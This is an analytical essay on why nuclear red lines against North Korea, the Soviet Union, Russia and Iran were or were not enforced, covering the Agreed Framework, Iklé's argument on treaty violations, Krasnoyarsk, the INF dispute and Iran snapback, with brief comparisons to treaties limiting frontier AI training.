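The Clinton administration proposed UN sanctions in stages, starting with restrictions on technical aid and cultural exchanges. North Korea replied that it would treat economic sanctions as an act of war. If it meant this, even mild sanctions risked war, which was also the main risk of severe ones.

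### Why the United States did not strike

Defense Secretary William Perry had ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. Ashton Carter (2003), then one of Perry's senior officials, recalled in *Three Crises with North Korea* that the Pentagon was very confident the plan would work. It expected the strike to bury the plutonium, avoid a radioactive plume and set the programme back many years.

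Perry worried about what would follow a strike. In the Los Angeles Times interview *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017), he compared a strike to a book whose first chapter could be happy. In the second, North Korea attacks South Korea with conventional weapons. In the third, the fighting grows and the regime, seeing that it is losing, turns to nuclear weapons. Perry was sure that the United States and South Korea would win. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* reported that he and Carter prepared to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably follow.

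The northern districts of Seoul lie about 30 kilometres from North Korean territory. *Lost Seoul?* (2025), a study of the artillery threat, reviews earlier estimates of the damage:

- A RAND analyst judged that around 1995 North Korea could perhaps fire 200,000 long-range rounds into South Korea on the first day. A barrage on greater Seoul lasting three to five minutes might kill or injure 7,500 civilians.
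- A 2012 analysis put deaths from an artillery attack on Seoul at about 30,000.
- Estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service ran as high as 300,000 deaths in the first few days.

*Lost Seoul?* itself gives much lower estimates of about 2,600 civilian deaths in Seoul if North Korea attacked during a crisis, and about 4,600 in the worst case, a surprise attack by unexpectedly capable forces. Only about 160 heavy guns and 160 rocket launchers would be available to hit the city. The guns fire about two rounds every five minutes, residents can take shelter, and South Korean and American rockets would quickly start destroying the launchers.

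These results don't show that Perry was wrong in 1994, because they depend heavily on South Korea's modern weapons and on thirty years of decay in the North Korean army. They also cover only deaths from artillery in Seoul, not injuries, the rest of the war or any nuclear attack. In December 1993, the head of the US Air Force said he couldn't tell whether American forces would stop an invasion before it reached Seoul. The Nautilus Institute's *Military Options in Korea's End Game* argues that Kim encouraged such doubts by threatening drastic action whenever Washington seemed to be considering force. By 1995 outside analysts were concluding that the defences would hold, but Clinton had to decide with the advice he had in 1994.

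South Korea would have suffered most in a war, and its government did not want one. "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April 1994, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014). Perry replied, "We will not initiate war," but added that the allies should not invite one by being weak. South Korea also feared a North Korean collapse, after which one of its government agencies thought reunification could cost $200–500 billion over ten years. Berry found that when Washington was tough or cautious, the South Korean government tended to urge the opposite.

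Sanctions also depended on other governments. China supplied much of North Korea's oil and food and could veto any Security Council resolution. That spring it got the Council to replace a proposed American resolution with a weaker statement. Ethnic Koreans in Japan sent North Korea $600 million to $1.8 billion a year, by some estimates. Japan could have cut off that money, but it told Washington in June that it couldn't support sanctions. Russia was willing to support them, but its support was not enough.

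### The freeze and the end of the easy target

Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and got Kim Il Sung to agree to pause North Korea's nuclear program. Kim died in July, but the talks resumed and on 21 October produced the Agreed Framework. North Korea would shut down the Yongbyon reactor, stop building two larger ones and leave the fuel rods in cooling ponds under IAEA inspection. In return, the United States and its allies would supply fuel oil and build two reactors less suited to making bomb material, at a cost of about $4 billion.

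The two suspected waste sites would stay closed to inspectors for about five years. Washington was putting off the question of whether North Korea already had a bomb in order to stop it from making more. Berry noted at the time that officials who had called for a "nuclear-free Korean peninsula" now worried less about what North Korea had already built.

The deal to freeze North Korea's plutonium program was probably a good exchange. Ashton Carter testified that inspectors verified the freeze for eight years and that without it North Korea could have had enough plutonium for about fifty bombs by 2003. The freeze also kept the fuel rods in one known place, where the United States could still have bombed them if the deal failed.

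The deal covered uranium much less thoroughly. It committed North Korea to take steps towards carrying out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment plants, as the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* explains. But nobody regularly inspected the country for hidden plants. In October 2002 George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the next month the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty.

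By early February, news reports said that North Korea was moving the rods by truck. Carter told the Senate that the rods were going where they could "neither be inspected nor entombed by an airstrike", and that "the world does nothing". The United States was then preparing to invade Iraq, which made a second war harder to contemplate. South Korea's president-elect, Roh Moo-hyun, was trying to get Washington to rule out force, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003*. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes how China kept the Security Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test three years later.

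In April North Korean diplomats told an American delegation in Beijing that their country had nuclear weapons and had finished reprocessing the rods. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology* adds that they threatened to transfer weapons to other countries or "display" them. Whether or not all of this was true, the United States could no longer rely on an air strike on Yongbyon to bury the plutonium, whereas in the spring of 1994 it had known where those six bombs' worth were.

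Each later step made using force more dangerous. The 2006 test showed that North Korea could produce a nuclear explosion, though a small one. By early 2007 it had built an estimated eight to ten bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea pact marks major shift for Bush*. An attacker would have needed to find all of them or risk nuclear retaliation. Most estimates of the sixth test's yield exceeded 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. After the missile tests of 2017, an attacker also had to consider retaliation against American cities as well as South Korean and Japanese ones.

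### How the line moved

Each time North Korea crossed a line, American officials drew a new one a little further on. In 1993 Clinton had ruled out any North Korean nuclear capability. In testimony in February 2003, Carter accepted that North Korea might already have a bomb or two, but said the United States could not allow "serial production". In May 2003 Bush and Roh said they would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, a month after North Korean diplomats had claimed to have them.

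In October 2006, just before North Korea's first nuclear test, the American envoy Christopher Hill said that the country could have a future or nuclear weapons but not both. Hours after the test, Bush warned that passing nuclear weapons or material to others would be a "grave threat" for which he would hold North Korea fully accountable. This new red line concerned sales, but North Korea was already helping Syria build a reactor.

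Washington had a good reason to move the line each time. Deterring North Korea from selling a bomb was probably easier than compelling it to give one up, and a government that kept threatening over a step already taken would remind everyone that it had done nothing. But each move gave North Korea reason to expect that if it got past the next line quickly, Washington would adjust again.

The last red line concerned a missile that could reach the United States. In January 2017 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, said that his country was close to testing an intercontinental missile, and Trump, then president-elect, tweeted, "It won't happen!" The Carnegie Endowment (2017) read this as a promise to stop North Korea from acquiring a nuclear missile that could threaten the United States, but not necessarily to stop the test. It warned that others might treat the tweet as a red line whatever Trump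 had intended. In April Ted Galen Carpenter wrote that Kim was already crossing several lines drawn by Trump and earlier presidents, even though the United States had sent an aircraft carrier group and repeatedly said that all options were open.

Van Jackson, an editor at the website War on the Rocks, pointed out that North Korea couldn't strictly prove it could hit the United States with a nuclear weapon until it did so. He also asked why this line should be worth a war when North Korea had already shown it could strike American bases in the region. More than 100,000 American troops were stationed across the Pacific, and a war over the missile would have endangered many of them.

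After North Korea tested a longer-range missile in November 2017, the Security Council cut the country's oil supplies through Resolution 2397 and promised more cuts after another such launch. Trump met Kim in 2018 and 2019 but did not get him to disarm. A Wilson Center study (2018) recommended trying to freeze North Korea's capabilities at their existing level, which would have moved the red line again.

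In November 2026 Kim ignored another offer from Trump to meet. A few days later he visited plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons* reported that he also wanted to deploy tactical nuclear weapons more widely and called North Korea's nuclear status "absolutely inviolable". Zwirko's *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (2026) adds that Kim inspected warhead designs and dismissed the idea that he needed other countries to accept them.

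### When a threat stops being believable

A simple calculation shows how a threat can lose its force even if the government making it is as determined as ever. Let H be the harm if the forbidden step succeeds, and q the chance that a strike prevents it. Doing nothing damages the threatening government's reputation by R. The strike itself costs C and has a probability p of starting a war that does harm W. Striking is worthwhile if

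qH + R > C + pW

The highest risk of war at which a strike is still worthwhile is therefore

p* = (qH + R − C) / W

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. They keep H at 100, R at 10 and C at 5 throughout.

| Stage | Chance the strike works (q) | Harm from a war (W) | Highest acceptable risk of war (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb material at one known site | 0.8 | 400 | 21 percent |
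| Material moved to unknown places | 0.3 | 400 | 9 percent |
| Several bombs that could hit an ally | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1.3 percent |
| Missiles that could hit the threatening country | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.3 percent |

The acceptable risk falls because a strike can prevent less at each stage and a war would do more harm. Doubling H in the last row, on the view that missiles make North Korea twice as dangerous, raises the acceptable risk only to 0.5 percent. Stronger words don't raise it much either. In the third row, R would have to rise from 10 to 410 to bring the acceptable risk back to 21 percent.

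The target weighs the harm a strike would do against the value of the weapon. If a strike would do it 1,000 units of harm and the weapon is worth 100, it will stop only if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 10 percent. A threat can therefore deter a target that doubts it, as long as some real chance of a strike remains. By the third row, a strike makes sense only if the threatening government is almost certain that no war would follow, and a target that can retaliate has a strong reason to make that government doubt this.

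A deal also changes the comparison. Suppose that in the first row a freeze has a 60 percent chance of preventing the harm and has drawbacks worth 5, so its value is 55. Leaving reputation aside, a strike is worth 75 minus 400p, where p is the risk of war, so it is better than the freeze only if that risk is below 5 percent. Perry thought some military reaction was very likely, so with numbers like these he would have preferred the freeze, even though a strike was more likely to destroy the plutonium.

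An AI developer that has promised to halt training may face a similar problem if each new model brings in more revenue, because each delay then makes halting more expensive.

### Could anything have stopped the programme?

Some of the best evidence that force was feasible comes from officials who had held back in 1994. Two of them, Carter and Perry, urged the United States in June 2006 to destroy a long-range missile that North Korea was fuelling for a test (*If Necessary, Strike and Destroy*, 2006). The missile was a single visible target on a launch pad, so hitting it didn't require finding hidden plutonium. Bush didn't strike, and the missile failed soon after launch in July.

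Carter and Perry may have been right that North Korea would tolerate the loss of one missile. But North Korea had already said it had nuclear weapons, and nobody could be sure it would see the attack as limited. Destroying the missile would also have left the bombs intact. The chance to destroy most of the available plutonium came earlier, before the fuel rods left Yongbyon. A strike then was militarily feasible, but South Korea, whose capital was within range of North Korean weapons, didn't want the war it might start.

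Others think that diplomacy was working until the United States dropped it. Charles Pritchard, an American envoy to North Korea, said in an account published by the Arms Control Association that after he passed on a reply from Pyongyang, his superiors told him not to answer it. He heard that Bush had a "gut feeling" against long talks. Another article from the association reported that North Korea was offering to give up its weapons programmes in return for better relations, and argued that Washington should at least have tested the offer. Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, blamed the swings in policy between and within administrations, which gave North Korea room to manoeuvre.

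The eight-year freeze strongly supports this view, and so does the deal that came later. Bush had demanded complete dismantlement before North Korea got any reward. In 2007, after the bombs and the test, he accepted a deal that offered rewards along the way. According to Högklint, North Korea obtained oil, sanctions relief, $25 million in frozen funds and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and had broken its commitments by 2009.

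North Korea's pursuit of enrichment during the freeze weakens the argument, because it suggests that the country wanted to keep a route to the bomb open, though talks might have stopped this too. Even so, letting the plutonium freeze collapse over uranium made the more urgent problem worse. In 2003 the uranium programme was years from producing much material, while the rods could supply plutonium for six bombs within months.

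A third view is that no penalty Washington could have used would have been enough. Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* that the threat of American sanctions prevents nuclear programmes when it is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), discussing the book, list trade, aid and American troops among the kinds of dependence he means. North Korea had little of any of these. China could have hurt North Korea far more but didn't want it to collapse. Berry had already warned that if the regime believed its survival depended on nuclear weapons, it would be unlikely to trade them for anything. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003 and fell from power in 2011, and North Korean officials called his decision to give them up a mistake.

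This view is convincing for the years after 2006, when North Korea had bombs to give up and little more to fear from sanctions. It is less convincing for 1994, when North Korea accepted a freeze in return for oil and a promise of reactors. Perhaps no penalty could have made North Korea renounce the bomb permanently, but a fairly cheap deal kept its largest known supply of plutonium out of bombs for eight years.

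## After a breach is proved, treaty remedies and automatic penalties

In early 2003 the United States knew that North Korea was moving its fuel rods by truck and did nothing to stop it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had described this kind of failure in "After Detection – What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Governments were then discussing a nuclear test ban and worrying mostly about whether they could detect a secret test. Iklé argued that detection does not deter a violator who expects to escape the consequences.

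### Iklé's argument

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's central claim that a government will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Before signing an agreement, a government therefore has to ask what it will be willing and able to do if another party violates it. Iklé had begun to answer this question in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), which considered world opinion, political reactions and two kinds of military response.

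He expected little of world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would be hard to keep up, because the injured government usually cares more about other policies than about punishing a violation that has already succeeded. Reagan's treatment of Pakistan fits this description closely.

The first military response, which Iklé called restorative, puts the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty. That side might build the weapons it had agreed not to build. But the violator then risks nothing by cheating, because it gains if it isn't caught and the two sides are level if it is. A punitive response goes further and leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

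A little algebra shows how much depends on the response. Let G be the gain from successful cheating, d the chance of detection and r the chance that detection leads to a response. If the response only restores the balance, the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − dr)G

which is never below zero. If the response also inflicts a punishment P, cheating stops being worthwhile only when

P > G(1 − dr) / (dr)

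Suppose inspectors catch 95 percent of violations but governments respond to only 5 percent of those they catch. To deter a violation, the punishment then has to be about 20 times the violator's gain. If inspectors catch only half of violations but governments respond to 60 percent of those, a punishment of 2.3 times the gain is enough.

Punishment also harms the side that imposes it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race, and he doubted that democracies would accept both. Roberts points out that Iklé meant his title as a real question, though opponents of arms control have since quoted it as if the answer were obviously "nothing". Roberts also describes a difficulty that did not arise in the two-bloc contest Iklé was writing about, which is that most violations of a treaty with many members endanger only a few of them. Middle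 Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each could build early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior might guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so one in the wrong place could be the first sign of a forbidden defence.

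In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern border. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, explains that the Soviets chose the site because a legal one in the far north had brutal weather and no infrastructure. Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But Katayev (1986), an internal note by the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev, conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty.

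The treaty gave no one the power to rule on violations or enforce compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each side analysed its own intelligence and took complaints to a joint commission. If the commission failed to resolve a complaint, that side could withdraw. The United States could also declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty.

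That threat was weaker than it sounded. At a White House meeting in July 1988, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed declaring a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. They argued that the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence fairly quickly once the treaty was gone. The CIA and others replied that Moscow shouldn't benefit from breaking the rules, and that it could soon equip the empty buildings. Reagan ordered a study of possible responses. As Iklé had predicted, the obvious way to restore the balance would have hurt the injured side more than the violator.

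Washington could withhold the next treaty. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear weapons. On 31 August 1988, the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that while the radar stood it was "impossible to conclude any future arms agreements" on those weapons. Even a complete freeze in construction would not be enough.

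The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Soviet negotiators had offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. They later proposed converting it to another use. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, the American officials Nitze and Timbie advised Secretary of State George Shultz that both antennas and the buildings that held them had to be removed, but that the power supply might stay. Their test was that rebuilding the radar should take as long as the treaty's negotiators had assumed in 1972.

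Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 and promised President Bush to dismantle the radar unconditionally. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar "a clear violation" the next month, and dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, thinks Moscow also hoped to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty and so block Reagan's planned missile defence. If so, the concession worked for about twelve years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, as the treaty allowed.

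### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but allowed missiles with the same ranges on ships and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) cites a November 2018 account by Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, that Russia used this exemption to hide its development of a banned missile. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible alone, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with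 a forbidden range.

On-site inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The United States noticed suspicious activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014. It didn't publicly name the missile until late 2017, after Russia had begun to deploy it.

Russia denied the breach and said the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. It also complained about American target missiles, armed drones and land-based launchers in Romania. Stefanovich, a Russian analyst, notes that Russia had raised the first of these as early as 1999, and that the treaty's joint commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Soon after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the kind used in Romania. The test was legal by then, but it supported Russia's claim about what the launchers could do.

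The two governments never agreed on the facts. The State Department reported that it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Podvig and Woolf judge that the United States had convincing evidence that both launchers had fired the same missile, but shared it only with some NATO allies. Iklé had wanted evidence that would strike the public as authoritative and impartial, which secret evidence can't do even when it is right. More recently, a technical analysis in The Insider concluded that the missile's range far exceeds the limit.

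Washington's remedies were modest. Obama's administration sought talks, but apparently expected Russia to admit the violation as part of any settlement. In December 2017 Trump's administration announced economic measures against those who had developed and built the Russian missile. It also announced research on an American missile of the same range, and the treaty allowed such research. Earlier that year, Defense Secretary James Mattis had said the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", which made a larger response hard to justify.

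In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that its range did not violate the treaty, if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials replied that an inspection could not establish a missile's range and that Russia had to destroy the system. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

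When the United States left the treaty, both it and Russia regained the right to build such missiles. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against his country, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Another senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since August.

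### Why one breach ended in compliance

The radar was much easier to argue about than a missile's range, which nobody could determine by looking at the missile. The radar was a large building in a known place, and three members of Congress visited it in 1987.

But proof can't be the whole explanation. Katayev's note shows that at least one Soviet official had privately accepted the American reading by December 1986, almost three years before Gorbachev gave way. During those years the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty and came close to agreeing START, so the radar became an obstacle to something Gorbachev wanted. Podvig and Woolf likewise give most weight to whether both governments wanted arms control to continue. After 2014, relations between Washington and Moscow were so bad that there was no comparable treaty to withhold.

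The radar and the missile also differed in military value. Podvig and Woolf think the radar would have been useless for managing a missile defence, so giving it up meant losing money and prestige but little military strength. Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk post, guesses that Russian generals wanted the 9M729 to recover what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987. If he is right, ending the treaty did little to punish Russia. Trump also had a reason to leave, since China had never joined and was building missiles of the same kind.

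### Who has to act

In both disputes the injured government had to choose a penalty after the breach, when it could see how the penalty would affect its other interests. An automatic penalty is meant to settle that choice before any breach occurs. Few penalties are completely automatic, though, so it helps to ask who must act, or fail to act, for a penalty to take effect.

| Arrangement | What brings the penalty about | What happens if nobody acts |
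|---|---|---|
| ABM and INF treaties | The injured government chooses a response | No penalty |
| Resolution 2397 on North Korea | Nine votes in the Security Council and no veto | No penalty |
| Pressler amendment | The president does not certify | Aid stops |
| Snapback on Iran | One party to the deal complains, and the Council does not vote to keep sanctions lifted | After a complaint, sanctions return |

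*Resolution 2397 (2017)* provided for further UN Security Council penalties against North Korea but did not make them automatic. It limited the country's imports to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year, and committed the Council to restrict petroleum further if North Korea carried out another nuclear test or long-range missile launch. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, told the Council that this bound it to act, as Kazinform's *UN Security Council unanimously adopts new sanctions against North Korea* reported. But the clause set no new limit or effective date, so the Council would have to pass another resolution to tighten the restrictions.

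North Korea launched an intercontinental missile on 24 March 2022. The United States then circulated a draft Security Council resolution for nine weeks. According to Magnier (2022), the draft would have cut the limit on North Korea's crude oil imports to 3 million barrels. Thirteen members voted for it on 26 May, but Russia and China vetoed it.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, argued that only a new resolution could keep the promise made in 2017, as recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022). China's ambassador replied that sanctions would not solve the problem, and blamed Washington for failing to reciprocate when North Korea eased tensions in 2018. Russia's ambassador called tighter sanctions inhumane and said that those imposed since 2006 had not worked. Both governments had voted for Resolution 2397.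 Their objections, which may have been sincere, were to the penalty, and nobody in the debate needed to deny that the launch had taken place.

The vetoes had one automatic consequence, a debate in the General Assembly. A rule the Assembly had adopted a month earlier requires one within ten working days of any veto, and Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) gives the date of this debate as 8 June. North Korea's oil limits did not change, and a debate is close to the appeal to world opinion that Iklé thought so weak.

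### How snapback worked

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal expected this problem. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, and knew that Russia or China might veto an ordinary resolution. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore reversed the vote:

1. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by Iran.
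2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. Unless that resolution passed, six earlier resolutions took effect again at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China could vote for that resolution, but Britain, France or the United States could veto it.

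Even a penalty that needs no vote depends on other governments accepting that the right party triggered it. This flaw in the procedure became clear in August 2020, when the United States tried to use it. The Trump administration had left the deal two years earlier but argued that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and its president declined to act. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

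Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, but their right to use snapback would expire on 18 October 2025. That summer they offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not meet those terms, and the three countries notified the Council on 28 August.

On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections, which the Europeans considered insufficient. Ten days later the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes, restrictions on ballistic missiles and the old demand that Iran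 stop enriching uranium.

The resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed for lack of votes, so no veto was needed. The reversed vote still mattered because if the Europeans had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them, even if the same nine members had voted in favor.

### The legal dispute and its effects

Russia and China argued that the notice was invalid because the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure, which could take about five weeks. They also accused the Europeans of breaking the deal by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits after 2018 and by keeping some sanctions that were due to end in October 2023. They said that a party that doesn't keep its side of an agreement can't use the rights the agreement gave it.

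The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and had spent years trying to settle the dispute. The wording of Resolution 2231 favours them, because it required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance and notify the Council. The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is stronger as a matter of fairness, because Iran had stayed within the deal's limits for a year after the United States left and got little of the trade it had been promised.

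Compliance since then has followed the votes fairly closely. The European Union restored the UN sanctions within two days, along with its own, including a ban on Iranian oil imports. Britain, Japan and Turkey also took measures. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and in October joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. They also opposed reviving the UN committee and expert panel that used to monitor the sanctions. The arms embargo is weak without Russia and China, because they are the most likely suppliers of major weapons to Iran.

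The sanctions also failed to get inspectors back in. Iran said snapback had voided its September arrangement with the IAEA, and formally ended the arrangement in November. In April 2026, von Hippel and Mousavian wrote in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites Israel and the United States had bombed, presumably for fear that their findings would be used to choose targets. Those attacks had also stopped enrichment before the sanctions returned, so the absence of enrichment doesn't show whether snapback worked.

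Snapback removed the veto, but governments were still reluctant to punish violations. Although Iran exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, the Europeans waited six years to send a notice, partly because they hoped to save the deal, a motive Iklé would have recognised.

### What automatic penalties cost

If a penalty is automatic, a mistaken finding will trigger it too. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan but failed to convince many US allies. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan based on evidence of weapons work, but critics never accepted that evidence.

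Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 checks involve a real breach, and that the test catches 95 percent of breaches but also wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent cases. It will raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28 percent of alarms will be real. Requiring a positive result from a second, independent test of the same accuracy raises that share to about 88 percent, but the tests will then miss two real breaches instead of one. The second test helps much less if it shares the first one's faults. The same tradeoff applies to an AI trigger that halts training after a single test result.

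Automatic penalties remove room to bargain, and some violations are better settled than punished. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially an existing single-warhead missile carrying several warheads. START forbade adding warheads to an existing type, and Russia got around this by declaring the RS-24 a new type. Podvig and Woolf think the United States could have treated this as a militarily significant violation, since it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of extra warheads. Instead the two governments agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container so that inspectors could tell it from the older missile. An automatic penalty would have ruled out that agreement. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how much the extra warheads mattered compared with keeping the treaty.

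Snapback was less flexible than this. It could only restore all six resolutions at once, so it was far too severe a response to Iran's first small breaches. Its expiry date then forced the Europeans to choose between using it and losing it while talks were still possible. Now that they have used it, they can't easily offer to lift the sanctions in return for concessions, because that would take a new resolution, which any permanent member, including the United States, could veto. Iran therefore has less reason to believe that concessions would bring relief.

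A government that expects a penalty may prefer to quit the agreement. Iran stated in the 2015 nuclear deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Iranian politicians also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Iran was still a member in April 2026. Snapback, the deal's mechanism for restoring sanctions, could be used to punish Iran for breaking the deal but not the United States for abandoning it. Von Hippel and Mousavian point out that neither the Security Council nor the IAEA's board objected when Trump abandoned the deal.

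Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the same problem for a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. He assumes that no signatory could physically stop another's training, so powerful states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, he argues, a treaty that is too hard to leave makes cheating more likely. He recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. This would let signatories respond if an outsider began to catch up. But a state facing a penalty could use the same clause, so any penalty that took longer than four months to harm it would give it time to withdraw.

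## When lines were enforced and what enforcement achieved

In the 1970s the United States quietly pressured two allies, South Korea and Taiwan, into giving up secret nuclear weapons programmes, without announcing a red line. Israel, later joined by the United States, used force against nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Pressure worked better than force in these cases, though it was used on easier targets.

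### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In 1970 President Richard Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The country's ruler, Park Chung-hee, feared that the United States might abandon him and started a secret nuclear weapons programme. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) uses declassified papers to trace how Washington found out. South Korea needed a reprocessing plant to make bombs and was negotiating to buy one from France.

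American diplomats noticed South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons early. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to make them. By November Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff had learned that Park told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. The staff thought South Korea could have one by 1980 if it broke its safeguards, while an intelligence study in January 1975 estimated that it might take up to ten years. On either estimate, Washington had several years to act.

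The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised his government to be "direct, early, and firm". The State Department first approached the suppliers. A French official replied that there was little money in reprocessing plants and that France would accept a cancellation if somebody compensated the manufacturer. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, had already pressed it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and also wanted a veto over reprocessing the reactor's fuel.

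When Sneider asked South Korea to cancel the plant in September 1975, the acting foreign minister refused, saying that the plant was for "study and research purposes" and that Japan was doing the same thing. In October South Korea's ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small for weapons. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll answered that in a year of continuous operation it could produce 20 kg of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador called this "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to cancel.

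The threatened penalties were large. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* told Kissinger that officials wanted to warn Seoul it could lose an American loan for its second nuclear power reactor. A paper published by the National Security Archive put the credits at $249 million and reported that the chairman of a House banking subcommittee already opposed them. *Nuclear U-Turns* (Hersman and Peters, 2006) reports that Kissinger also threatened to withdraw all American forces. South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant. The National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* recounts that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

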